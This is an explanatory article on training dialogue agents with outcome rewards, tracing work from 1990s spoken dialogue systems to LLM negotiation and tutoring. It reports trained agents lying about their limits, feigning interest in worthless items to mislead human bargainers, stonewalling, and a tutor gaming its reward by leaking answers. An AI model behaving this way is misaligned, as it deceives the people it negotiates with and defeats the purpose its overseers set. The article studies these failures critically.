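# Task-Outcome Rewards for Goal-Directed Conversations: Negotiation, Tutoring, Persuasion and Support

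## How a conversation is scored by its result

An outcome reward is a single score for a whole conversation, based on what the conversation achieved rather than the quality of individual replies. The result might be the price a buyer pays, a student's ability to solve a problem after the tutoring ends, a donation, a calmer caller or a closed support ticket. Researchers use these scores to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that preceded a high score. This work began with spoken dialogue systems in the 1990s and now mostly uses large language models.

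An outcome reward depends on what happened by the end of the conversation, such as whether the buyer got the lower price or the student got the answer right, and not on how the replies read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more familiar way of training chat models, raters choose which of several replies they prefer, and the model learns to write that kind of reply.

Some work falls between the two. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the field had mostly focused on single replies, and proposes feedback that compares entire conversations. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a wider move in that direction. But a preference between two conversations is still an opinion about them, whereas an outcome reward is meant to be a fact about what a conversation brought about. Training is outcome-only when this reward is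 the only substantive signal and nothing penalizes how the model reached the result.

### The conversation as a decision problem

To apply reinforcement learning, one has to say who decides what, on which information, and when the number arrives. The usual form is the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices made in sequence. It has four parts here:

- The state is the conversation so far, plus anything the model privately knows, such as its budget.
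- The action is the model's next message.
- The environment is the counterpart, meaning the buyer, seller, student, customer, help-seeker or person being persuaded. The counterpart's reply joins the history and produces the next state.
- The reward is zero until the conversation ends, and then comes the score.

The policy is the model being trained, which serves as a rule for choosing the next message given the conversation so far. A rollout is one complete conversation that the policy generates during training.

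*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to haggling. The buyer is a language model that sees the dialogue, its own budget, the list price and a product description. At each turn it writes a private note, a message to the seller, and a formal move such as a bid. A second language model plays the seller. The episode ends when they reach a deal, when either side quits, or after six rounds. A deal divides the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept, and the buyer's reward is the share it captured (the full formula also includes penalties).

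Tutoring can be set up the same way. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the tutor chooses the next utterance and a fixed language model plays the student. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues point out that in ordinary chat training the next state is certain, because it is the old text plus the token the model chose. In tutoring, the student model samples its replies at random, so the same hint can lead to a breakthrough on one occasion and to confusion on another.

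The policy also cannot see everything that matters. *SocialRL* (2026) describes counterparts whose private goals the policy does not know. A seller's true cost and a student's misconception are similarly hidden. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses the partially observable form of the decision problem, where the model receives only a partial description of the true state. The model infers what it can from the conversation history. Hidden information also makes the score noisier, because a good sales call to someone who was never going to buy earns the same score as a bad one.

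The score can be very coarse. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a sales agent for a food-delivery company with a score of +1 if the person accepts the offer and −1 if the person refuses. The training objective is the average score over all the people the agent might call. Because the objective doesn't assess the messages themselves, a patient explanation and a veiled threat that both end in acceptance get the same score unless the designers add a term for conduct.

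The method also needs many conversations. Liu and colleagues ran 8 negotiations for each of 64 products, or 512 in total, before every update of the model. They trained for 60 updates, which makes roughly 30,000 negotiations. Hardly anyone can recruit enough people for that, so most of this training uses a simulated counterpart, a language model or other program that plays the other party. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that real users are generally unavailable during training and that faithful simulated users are hard to build.

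### From one score to every word

A conversation may run to thousands of tokens but receive only one score. Most recent work trains on that score with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compared the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares the rewards of different rollouts with one another.

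It works like this. From one starting point (the same product, the same maths problem) the policy produces a group of complete rollouts. Each gets its reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token the policy writes in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues mask the student's turns so that the tutor does not learn to write the student's lines. Training makes each of the policy's tokens more likely in its context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

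For example, a buyer with a budget of 100 might face a seller whose cost is 60, leaving a surplus of 40. Of four rollouts, three end in deals at 90, 80 and 70, and one ends without a deal. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, using the population formula given in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026).

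| Rollout | Share of surplus (reward) | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 90 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| Deal at 80 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| Deal at 70 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.34 |
| No deal | 0 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The deal at 90 saved the buyer money, but training still discourages it because the other deals were better. The advantages depend only on how the rollouts in a group compare with each other. Had the four rollouts ended at 73, 72, 71 and 70, the advantages would have been the same, and a price difference of three units would have affected training as strongly as the difference between a good deal and no deal. If all four had ended at the same price, the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

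Suppose the buyer got the deal at 70 by falsely claiming that another shop sold the item for 68. Every token of that rollout has an advantage of 1.34, so training reinforces the false claim as strongly as the greeting, the sensible question about delivery and everything else the buyer said.

This hardly matters for the greeting in the long run. Greetings appear in good and bad rollouts alike, so over many groups the upward and downward updates roughly cancel. But the method is designed to reinforce whatever raises the score, so if rollouts containing the invented offer tend to end at lower prices, training reinforces the offer repeatedly and it becomes a habit.

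The credit-assignment problem is working out which parts of a conversation produced its result. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) observe in *TreeHCA* that training can reinforce unhelpful turns in a successful rollout and penalize useful ones in a failed rollout. *RTPO* (2026) adds that comparisons between rollouts become misleading as the rollouts diverge. By the third turn, one buyer may face a seller asking 95 and another a seller who has already come down to 75. Their final scores are then a poor measure of what either buyer did at turn three, since each score also includes the effect of earlier turns and the luck of later ones.

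Researchers have tried several repairs:

- *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, in which a second model scores every step of a solution. *SocialRL* does something similar for social dialogue, with a reward for each utterance.
- Mukherjee and colleagues look for a turn after which the correct answer became less likely, go back to the point just before it, and sample different continuations from there. The continuations share a history, so the comparison between them is fair.
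- Zhang and colleagues have the simulated customer keep a running tally of willingness to accept. A turn that raised willingness in a call that ended in refusal gets credit despite the refusal.
- Jiang and colleagues train a model on logged conversations to predict the eventual result from any point, and score each candidate reply by that prediction.

How much this helps is not settled. Mukherjee and colleagues' technique had a higher combined score across seven question-answering benchmarks than every method they compared it with, but it needs a known correct answer, which a sales call doesn't have. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), which studies agents that use software tools over many turns, found that spreading the final score evenly over all turns worked better than rules of thumb for concentrating it on a few. Neither experiment involved persuading a person. The two results are compatible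 because the even spread did better when there was no new information about which turns mattered, whereas branching back to an earlier turn uses extra rollouts to get that information.

Better credit assignment would not discourage the invented rival offer. If the lie brought the price down, a perfect method would credit that sentence and reinforce it more than the rest.

### Where the number comes from

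The score can come from a real person, from a task record, or from a model's estimate.

A real person supplies it by doing or reporting something: buying, donating, rating their own distress. Jiang and colleagues describe how a company could train on this. It would release a policy to its users, log which conversations ended in, say, a purchase over some days or weeks, retrain the model on the log, and release it again. Such a score has the great merit of being about someone real. It is also slow, and the people on the other end bear the cost of whatever the policy tries. (The experiments in that paper used language models on both sides of the table.)

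Scoring a conversation from a task record requires no one's judgment. A program looks up the agreed price, or checks whether the customer's booking in the database is now what it should be. This check is exact and takes little compute, and an agent can't easily raise its score through flattery. But the check covers only what the record contains, not how the agent reached the result. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes its own tests as examining the final state "independently of the form of the trajectory", which is a fair description of the whole approach.

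When neither a person nor a record can supply the result, a model estimates it. This is often an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or classify a conversation. It may instead be the model simulating the other participant, which generates a statement that the participant now feels better or has changed their mind.

Many published rewards mix these sources, and calling them "verifiable" can obscure this. In the tutoring experiment, a program checks the student's final answer against the known solution. That check is a task record, but the student is a language model. The price in the bargaining experiment is equally exact, and a language model also agreed to it. One can verify the arithmetic in both experiments, but not whether a person would have behaved the same way.

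The table lists the five kinds of conversation and their usual scores. In it, answer leakage means that a tutor gives the student the solution instead of helping the student find it. Belief shift is the change in a person's stated belief or attitude from before the conversation to after it. A resolution is a support contact counted as solving the customer's problem, whether this was confirmed by the customer, checked in the records or merely assumed. Containment is the share of support contacts that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved.

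| Conversation | Usual measure | Who supplies it | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Share of surplus captured | Record of the agreed price | At the deal or the breakdown | Honesty; the other side's share; future dealings |
| Tutoring | Student's success on the problem | Answers from a real or simulated student, checked against a key | Straight after the dialogue | Answer leakage; memory a week later; new problems |
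| Persuasion | Acceptance, donation or belief shift | Real or simulated listener | At the end; for beliefs, also before the start | Truth of the arguments; later regret |
| Emotional support | Fall in distress or rise in mood | Help-seeker's rating, or a model's estimate | Before and after, or message by message | Whether relief lasts; whether the advice was sound |
| Customer support | Resolution or containment | Customer, company records or an assumption | When the contact ends, or days later | Customers who gave up; concessions against policy |

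Every measure in the second column is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. In tutoring, for example, a correct answer at the end of a session stands in for learning. A proxy is harmless as long as it rises and falls with the real goal, but training can weaken that link because it favors any behavior that raises the measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

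### Three separate faults

Bad behaviour from a policy trained on results can have quite different causes, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

The measure may omit part of the goal. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one tutor with no penalty for poor teaching, so the only substantive reward came from the student's success afterwards. The student's success rate on test problems rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues, up from 29.3% before training. A student who has just read the answer can repeat it and score as well as one who has learned to solve the problem. Testing the student a week later on a new problem would be a better measure, because giving away the solution should no longer raise the score.

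A reward can also encourage bad means even when it measures the right outcome. Liu and colleagues print two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, in which the buyer has a budget of 56 dollars. Before training, the buyer told the seller its maximum on the second turn and paid all of it. After training, it bid 30, said "I can go no higher", and got the bottle for 30. The statement was false, since the buyer could have paid up to 56. This is not reward hacking in the strict sense, because the buyer did keep the money and the reward was supposed to measure that. No refinement of the surplus formula would remove the incentive to lie. Somebody has to decide which means are out of bounds and put that into the training separately. People disagree somewhat about where the line falls. Many regard a bluff about one's own limit as ordinary haggling but would not say the same of an invented rival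 offer.

The last possibility is that the counterpart is unrealistic, so the policy learns to handle a program instead of a person, even if the measure is complete and the means are unobjectionable. Liu and colleagues use software to intercept any seller reply that breaks the seller's own cost limit, because the buyer would otherwise learn to exploit the mistake. Odd behaviour still gets through. In the cologne negotiation, the seller answered an opening bid of 10 dollars by saying it could not go below 30, asked for 35 when the buyer raised its bid, and then settled for 30. A human shopkeeper might occasionally do the same, but a buyer that has practised on thousands of such sellers may be good at bargaining in general or only with this one model, and the training reward is the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues try to make their simulated customers more realistic by calibrating them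 on more than 100,000 records of real sales calls, which should at least bring their manner of speech closer to that of real customers, though their decisions may still differ.

An episode can have more than one of these faults. The buyer that invented an offer of 68 from another shop used bad means, and it may also have succeeded only because the simulated seller never asked for the shop's name.

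## Task completion as a reward in spoken dialogue systems, 1997–2016

The first dialogue systems that researchers trained on task outcomes answered telephone calls. Callers wanted a train time, an email message or a restaurant's address, and the system had to work out each request from the output of a speech recognizer that often made mistakes. The experimenters usually assigned the task, so they could check afterwards whether the caller had got the right information. It was harder to decide how much a success should count if the caller had to answer ten questions to get it.

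### Weighing success against effort

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to decide. They started from a comparison of two Italian train-timetable systems. One asked callers to confirm what it had heard before going on. The other put its guess into the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and left the caller to object. The first system completed more calls, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could tell which mattered more. Walker and colleagues let callers' satisfaction ratings settle it, through this formula:

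performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

- κ (kappa) measures task success. The experimenters list the items the call had to convey, such as the two cities and the departure time, and count how many came through correctly. Kappa corrects that share for luck: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If a system gets 79.5% of the items right where chance would give 7.9%, its kappa is 0.777.
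- Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the time taken, or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding.
- N puts these quantities on one scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards.
- α and the w's are weights. A linear regression finds the values that best predict callers' satisfaction from success and costs.

The paper illustrates the method with invented data for sixteen callers. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances dropped out because it nearly duplicated the number of repairs. The quicker system had the lower kappa but scored higher overall, at 0.44 against −0.44, though the difference in scores was not quite significant. Under this formula, a system that gets more calls wrong can score higher if it wastes less of the caller's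 time, though real callers might weigh these factors differently. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that a system receives the same kappa credit for a slow local train as for an express.

Once the regression has supplied the weights, a program can compute the score from a call's log without new user ratings, so the score can serve as a reward. Walker and colleagues warned against reusing the weights for other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) supports this warning with tests in which the method predicted satisfaction much better for a train-timetable system than for a voice-dialling one, and could not distinguish between groups of users. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

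### From grading calls to choosing actions

PARADISE could be used to evaluate a finished call, but it didn't provide a way to choose a system's action at each turn. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) supplied a framework for making that choice. It describes a dialogue system by its states, actions and strategy (the paper's word for policy), which turns system design into an optimization problem. The designer writes an objective that combines whatever matters in the application, and an algorithm searches for the strategy that best meets it. With added assumptions about how one state leads to the next and how costs arise, the model becomes a Markov decision process, which researchers still use.

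Marilyn Walker, the first author of the PARADISE paper, combined the two ideas in ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used a PARADISE formula fitted to ELVIS calls as the reward. She argued that no simple reward was adequate, because satisfaction alone doesn't show whether the caller finished the task, and the effort a call requires depends on the task. Making callers confirm every utterance lowers their satisfaction without necessarily raising completion. She trained the policy on 219 dialogues with 73 people. It did significantly better than random exploration when six new people tried it, though that test had only 18 dialogues.

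### NJFun

NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It searched a database using the activity, place and time of day that the caller wanted. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, fixed most of the system's behaviour by hand and let it learn two kinds of decision. The first was whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or ask for a specific item, which narrows what the caller is likely to say and makes recognition easier. The second was whether to confirm an item or move on.

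These decisions came up in 42 states with two options each, so there were 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) possible policies. Each state consisted of only seven facts, including which item NJFun was working on, the speech recognizer's confidence score, and how many times NJFun had already asked for that item.

To train NJFun, 54 AT&T employees called it with up to six assigned tasks each, such as finding a winery near Lambertville to visit in the morning. NJFun picked at random whenever it had a choice of actions. The calls produced 311 complete dialogues, each scored +1 if NJFun queried the database with exactly the three items in the task and −1 otherwise. The score did not include user satisfaction or dialogue length, so NJFun was trained on outcome alone.

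Singh and colleagues then counted how often each state followed each action, which gave them estimated probabilities P, and worked backwards from the end of the call:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected score after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward R plus the value of the best action in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. In practice, it started with the open question, became more directive when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low.

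Another 21 employees tried this policy in 124 dialogues.

| Measure | Training calls | Test calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed exactly | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Exact completion, caller's first two tasks | 66% | 55% | below 0.3 |
| Exact completion, caller's last four tasks | 46% | 69% | below 0.001 |
| "Easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
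| Would use NJFun regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The gain in exact completion narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and it came entirely from callers' later tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy had adapted slightly to experienced callers, who supplied most of the training data. A company whose customers call only once would want a policy adapted to first-time callers. Callers weren't measurably happier with the new policy either, which is unsurprising because the reward wasn't based on their opinions.

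Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues therefore estimated how five standard hand-written policies would have done, using the few training calls that happened to follow each one. The best policy, which asked open questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 on the scale from −1 to +1. The same method gave the learned policy 0.67. But they had selected the learned policy using those same calls, and it averaged 0.274 with new callers. On this limited evidence, learning found a policy about as good as the best hand-written one. That was still useful because the designers couldn't agree on which hand-written policy was best.

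### Simulated callers

NJFun could learn from 311 calls because it had few states and choices. More ambitious systems needed far more data. In *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) observe that a system could in theory learn from live conversations with people or from recorded calls, but that the space of possible dialogues is too large. Collections of recordings typically held about 1,000 dialogues, but training needed about 10,000. Recordings also can't show how a caller would have answered a question the system never asked, and a new system has no recordings.

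The agenda-based simulator was one solution. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave their simulated caller a goal and an agenda. The goal lists what the caller wants (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and what the caller needs to find out (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom. A turn works as follows:

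1. The simulator takes one or a few items off the top of the stack and sends them to the dialogue system.
2. The dialogue system replies.
3. The simulator compares the reply with the goal, puts any new items on top of the stack, and removes items that the reply has made unnecessary.

If the system offers a wine bar and asks about the price range, the simulator adds "cheap" to the stack and then puts a correction on top, so the simulated caller first asks for beer and gives the price a turn later. The system and the simulator exchange coded acts such as inform(area = central) instead of speech. Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's probabilities by hand.

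Schatzmann and colleagues trained a policy on 60,000 simulated dialogues, with a reward of 20 points for success and a penalty of 1 point for every turn. Scores levelled off after roughly 25,000 dialogues. Then 40 people tried the policy in 160 dialogues, and 145 of those (90.6%) ended with a correct recommendation, although the recognizer's word error rate was nearly 30%. The experiment didn't compare the policy with any other, so it can't show that this one was better. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann and colleagues say that the policy was not necessarily optimal and that the important next step is to train the simulator on real calls.

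A crude simulator probably sufficed because the policy only had to learn when to ask, confirm, offer and answer. The simulator therefore only had to imitate a caller who knows what they want and corrects mistakes, which a stack of pending requests does fairly well. Simulators may not work as well for open-ended conversation, where Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that training against a role-playing language model brought no detectable gain with real people.

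With a reward of 20 for success minus one for each turn, an extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. If helping a caller would take six more turns, the policy scores better by ending the call if the chance of success is below 30%. Containment, a measure used in customer support, would count the abandoned call in the policy's favour. Designers could prevent the crudest version of this by restricting the system's actions. In the simulations of Levin and colleagues, the system could say goodbye as its first move, an option that Singh and colleagues removed from NJFun.

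### Asking the caller

These experiments could check success because each caller had an assigned goal. In a system open to the public, the caller's goal is unknown, but the system can ask whether the call succeeded. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) did this in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, using a telephone guide to about 150 venues in Cambridge. They paid people to call it and answer one question afterwards: "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

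A caller's answer about whether the call succeeded can disagree with an objective check. In one example, the task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller got the name and phone number, said thank you and hung up. The check recorded a failure because the address never came up, but the caller reported success, having received everything they had asked for. The caller had forgotten part of an assigned task, and someone arranging a real dinner might have remembered it. Paid callers also answer carelessly, and real callers are often unwilling to stay on the line to answer. Neither group can tell during the call whether the phone number is correct.

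An earlier remedy was to train only on calls where the rating and the check agreed. This still requires a known task, and it discards many calls, so Su and colleagues needed about 700 to obtain 500 usable ones. Their own method trains a second model to predict the caller's rating. A neural network condenses each finished call into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, uses these to calculate the probability that the caller would report success, allowing for some random error in the ratings. After the first 50 calls, the system asked the caller for a rating only when this probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise relied on the prediction. The policy received 20 points for success, reported or predicted, minus one point per turn.

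Between the 500th and 850th training calls, callers reported success 90.9% of the time with this system and 87.1% with one that treated every rating as correct. Over three training runs, this system asked for a rating in only 454 of 2,550 calls.

However, the prediction errors were all failed calls that the model mistook for successes. Among the calls where the system relied on its prediction, callers rated 204 as failures, and the model recognized only 52% of them. The policy therefore received the success bonus for nearly half of the failed calls. This did little visible harm when about nine calls in ten succeeded. A policy with more freedom might have come to fail more often in ways that the model mistook for success, and the final evaluation might not have revealed this, because it also consisted of callers' ratings.

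### Why the reward seemed safe

By 2016, a typical reward for these systems combined a large bonus for success with a small penalty for each turn. Su and colleagues cautioned that this might be too simple for many commercial uses, where satisfaction also depends on other qualities. They did not discuss whether it could teach a system to mislead callers, and they had little reason to, because their policy chose among 20 actions and templates turned each choice into words. NJFun chose between two options at a time, and its designers had written the prompts so that even a random sequence of them would make sense to a caller.

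A dialogue system that chooses from a fixed list of actions can, at worst, ask needless questions or fail to check what it heard. It can't falsely claim that every other museum is closed, because nobody wrote that sentence. This protection came from the list of permitted actions rather than from the reward. When researchers moved to systems that compose their own sentences, they still scored the end of the conversation but no longer had a list of everything the system could say.

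## Bargaining agents trained on deal value, 2017–2023

In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained a bargaining agent that wrote its messages word by word, without a list of permitted sentences. They rewarded it with the points it won in each negotiation. Bargaining suited this kind of training because the conversation can take many turns but the result is easy to measure.

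### Books, hats and balls

In the game, two players divide five to seven items, each a book, hat or ball. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. Some items have value for both players, so they can't both get 10. When one player declares a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries conflict. After ten turns, they may also end the game without a deal, which scores zero for both.

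Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They paid 15 cents per game, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and under eight words per turn, and about 80% ended in a deal.

Lewis and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network to predict these dialogues word by word from one player's side, given that player's values. This imitation model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they tried to make it bargain harder.

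They used reinforcement learning, with one copy of the imitation model practising against another copy. The second copy stayed fixed and served as the simulated counterpart. After each dialogue, the algorithm made the learner's words more or less likely according to this weight:

weight of the word at position t = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the number of points the learner won, μ is the running average of r over earlier dialogues, and T is the length of the dialogue. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so later words count for more. μ serves as the baseline, as the group mean does in GRPO. Training used 4,086 simulated dialogues.

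Lewis and colleagues also had the agent plan while bargaining. Before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. These simulations, which they call rollouts, don't change the model. Planning can help when the agent receives an offer. The imitation model will often accept even if a counter-offer would earn more, because there are fewer ways to say yes than to make a counter-offer.

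### Scores against the simulation and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested each version against the imitation model and against Mechanical Turk workers, and told the workers they were bargaining with other people. The table gives the agent's average points first and its partner's second, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Agent | Points against imitation model | Deals | Points against people | Deals |
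|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements scored nearly twice as many points as the imitation model when the two bargained with each other. Against people it averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation model had. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but it did so in only 57.2% of its talks (8.0 × 0.572 ≈ 4.6). The people bargaining with it averaged 4.2 points, down from 5.8 against the imitation model.

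Lewis and colleagues state that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with humans. It raised the agent's average score on completed deals from 6.2 to 6.4, but lowered the average over all negotiations from 4.7 to 4.3. Planning without reinforcement learning was the only version that scored higher than plain imitation over all negotiations with humans.

### Feigned interest and repeated demands

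The agent with both improvements took 7.2 turns per dialogue with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, because it accepted offers less readily. It also tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and many people walked away with nothing rather than give in.

The models also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happens because, in the human dialogues, a message that begins with "I agree" usually comes at the end, and the other player rarely keeps bargaining after it. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that a counter-offer is more likely to succeed if "I agree" comes first.

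The best-known finding is that the agents learned to pretend to want items that were worth nothing to them. One dialogue involved four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it wrote "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the person agreed. Because the agent had first demanded the books, it could present giving them up as a concession. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6.

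Lewis and colleagues call this deception and stress that nobody designed it. They note that the people in the dataset were generally honest, so the imitation model would rate a deceptive message as unlikely, but an agent that chooses messages by expected points may send it anyway. They report numerous cases but give no rate. The dialogue also doesn't establish that the agent had any idea of what the other player believed, since a crude habit of asking for almost everything at the start would look the same. Either way, the agent's demand misleads the other person about what it values, so the difference hardly matters to them. The problem was how the agent earned its points rather than what the reward measured.

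### Why stubbornness paid off in training

Failed talks also scored zero in training, so in principle the reward already penalized stubbornness, but the simulated counterpart almost never walked away. Four in five of the dialogues it had learned from ended in agreement, and phrases like "deal" and "I can do that" are common in them. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a negotiation in which the imitation model asks for nothing it values, accepts two books worth nothing to it, and scores 0 points to the trained agent's 8.

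An agent that practises only against the imitation model never learns that a greedy demand can lose it the deal. Adding reinforcement learning and planning raised the deal rate against the imitation model from 87.9% to 94.4% but lowered the rate against people from 76.5% to 57.2%. When Chawla and colleagues set two copies of the trained agent against each other, both kept repeating their demands instead of looking for a compromise.

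### Drift away from English, and the shutdown story

A reward based on points does not require the agents to write English. If both agents learn at once, they can drift into a private code that works for them but that people cannot read. Lewis and colleagues found that training both agents led them away from human language, so they trained only one. The other was a fixed model of human dialogue, and the learner had to use words it could respond to. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

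These precautions limited the drift. After reinforcement learning, the model's perplexity on human messages held back for testing rose from 5.47 to 5.86 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Lewis and colleagues point out that part of the increase may reflect a change in what the agent chose to say rather than worse English.

At the end of July 2017, several outlets falsely claimed that Facebook had hurriedly shut down its chatbots because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) describes the coverage, including the Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) explains that the researchers had reprogrammed the system, which was a research project and not a feature for Facebook's users. They wanted agents that could bargain with people, and nobody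 could understand the private code. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and said that nothing alarming had happened, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

### Separating strategy from wording

A year later, a group at Stanford went part of the way back to a fixed list of actions. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, split the agent into three parts:

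1. A parser uses simple rules to turn the other side's message into a coarse dialogue act. "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150).
2. A manager looks at the acts so far and chooses the next one, such as counter(price=245).
3. A generator finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the price.

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can alter the agent's strategy without touching its English.

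He et al. tried this on the books, hats and balls task and on a new one, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from a real Craigslist advertisement. They collected 6,682 human dialogues for the new task and compared three rewards. The utility reward depends on the agreed price. A buyer gets 1 at its private target price, a seller gets 1 at the listing price, and both get 0 halfway between. The fairness reward is higher when the two sides' utilities are closer. The length reward counts the messages in the dialogue. A failed negotiation scores −1 under all three.

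These are the results with people on the Craigslist task, for agents built from the three parts:

| Agent | Utility | Deals | Messages | Human-likeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Imitation with a hand-written price rule | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Utility reward | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness reward | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Length reward | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 | 3.0 |

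The utility-trained agent named a price and refused to change it. Its average utility of 1.00 evidently covers only completed deals, since four in five talks failed. If failures count as −1, as they did in training, its average with people is about −0.56, compared with about −0.11 for the imitation agent. He et al. attribute the agent's stubbornness to the simulated counterpart, which often gave in after a few rounds of insistence. Their price rule, which made the agent split the difference, earned less per deal, but three-quarters of the talks ended in a deal.

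The fairness-trained agent aimed for a price halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target. As a seller, it couldn't see that target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first. Its deals with people were on average more lopsided than the imitation agent's. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the published fairness scores appear to come from average utilities, which would let deals that favour the buyer cancel out deals that favour the seller.

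The length-trained agent asked more questions than the other models (42.4% of its messages as a buyer, against 30.2%) and put off making a formal offer. In one dialogue it proposed $36 for a fitness tracker, was told this was far too low, and proposed $36 three more times. Asking questions and stalling make sense for an agent rewarded for length, but few buyers or sellers would want either from an agent acting for them. Its dialogues with people were also shorter than the imitation agent's.

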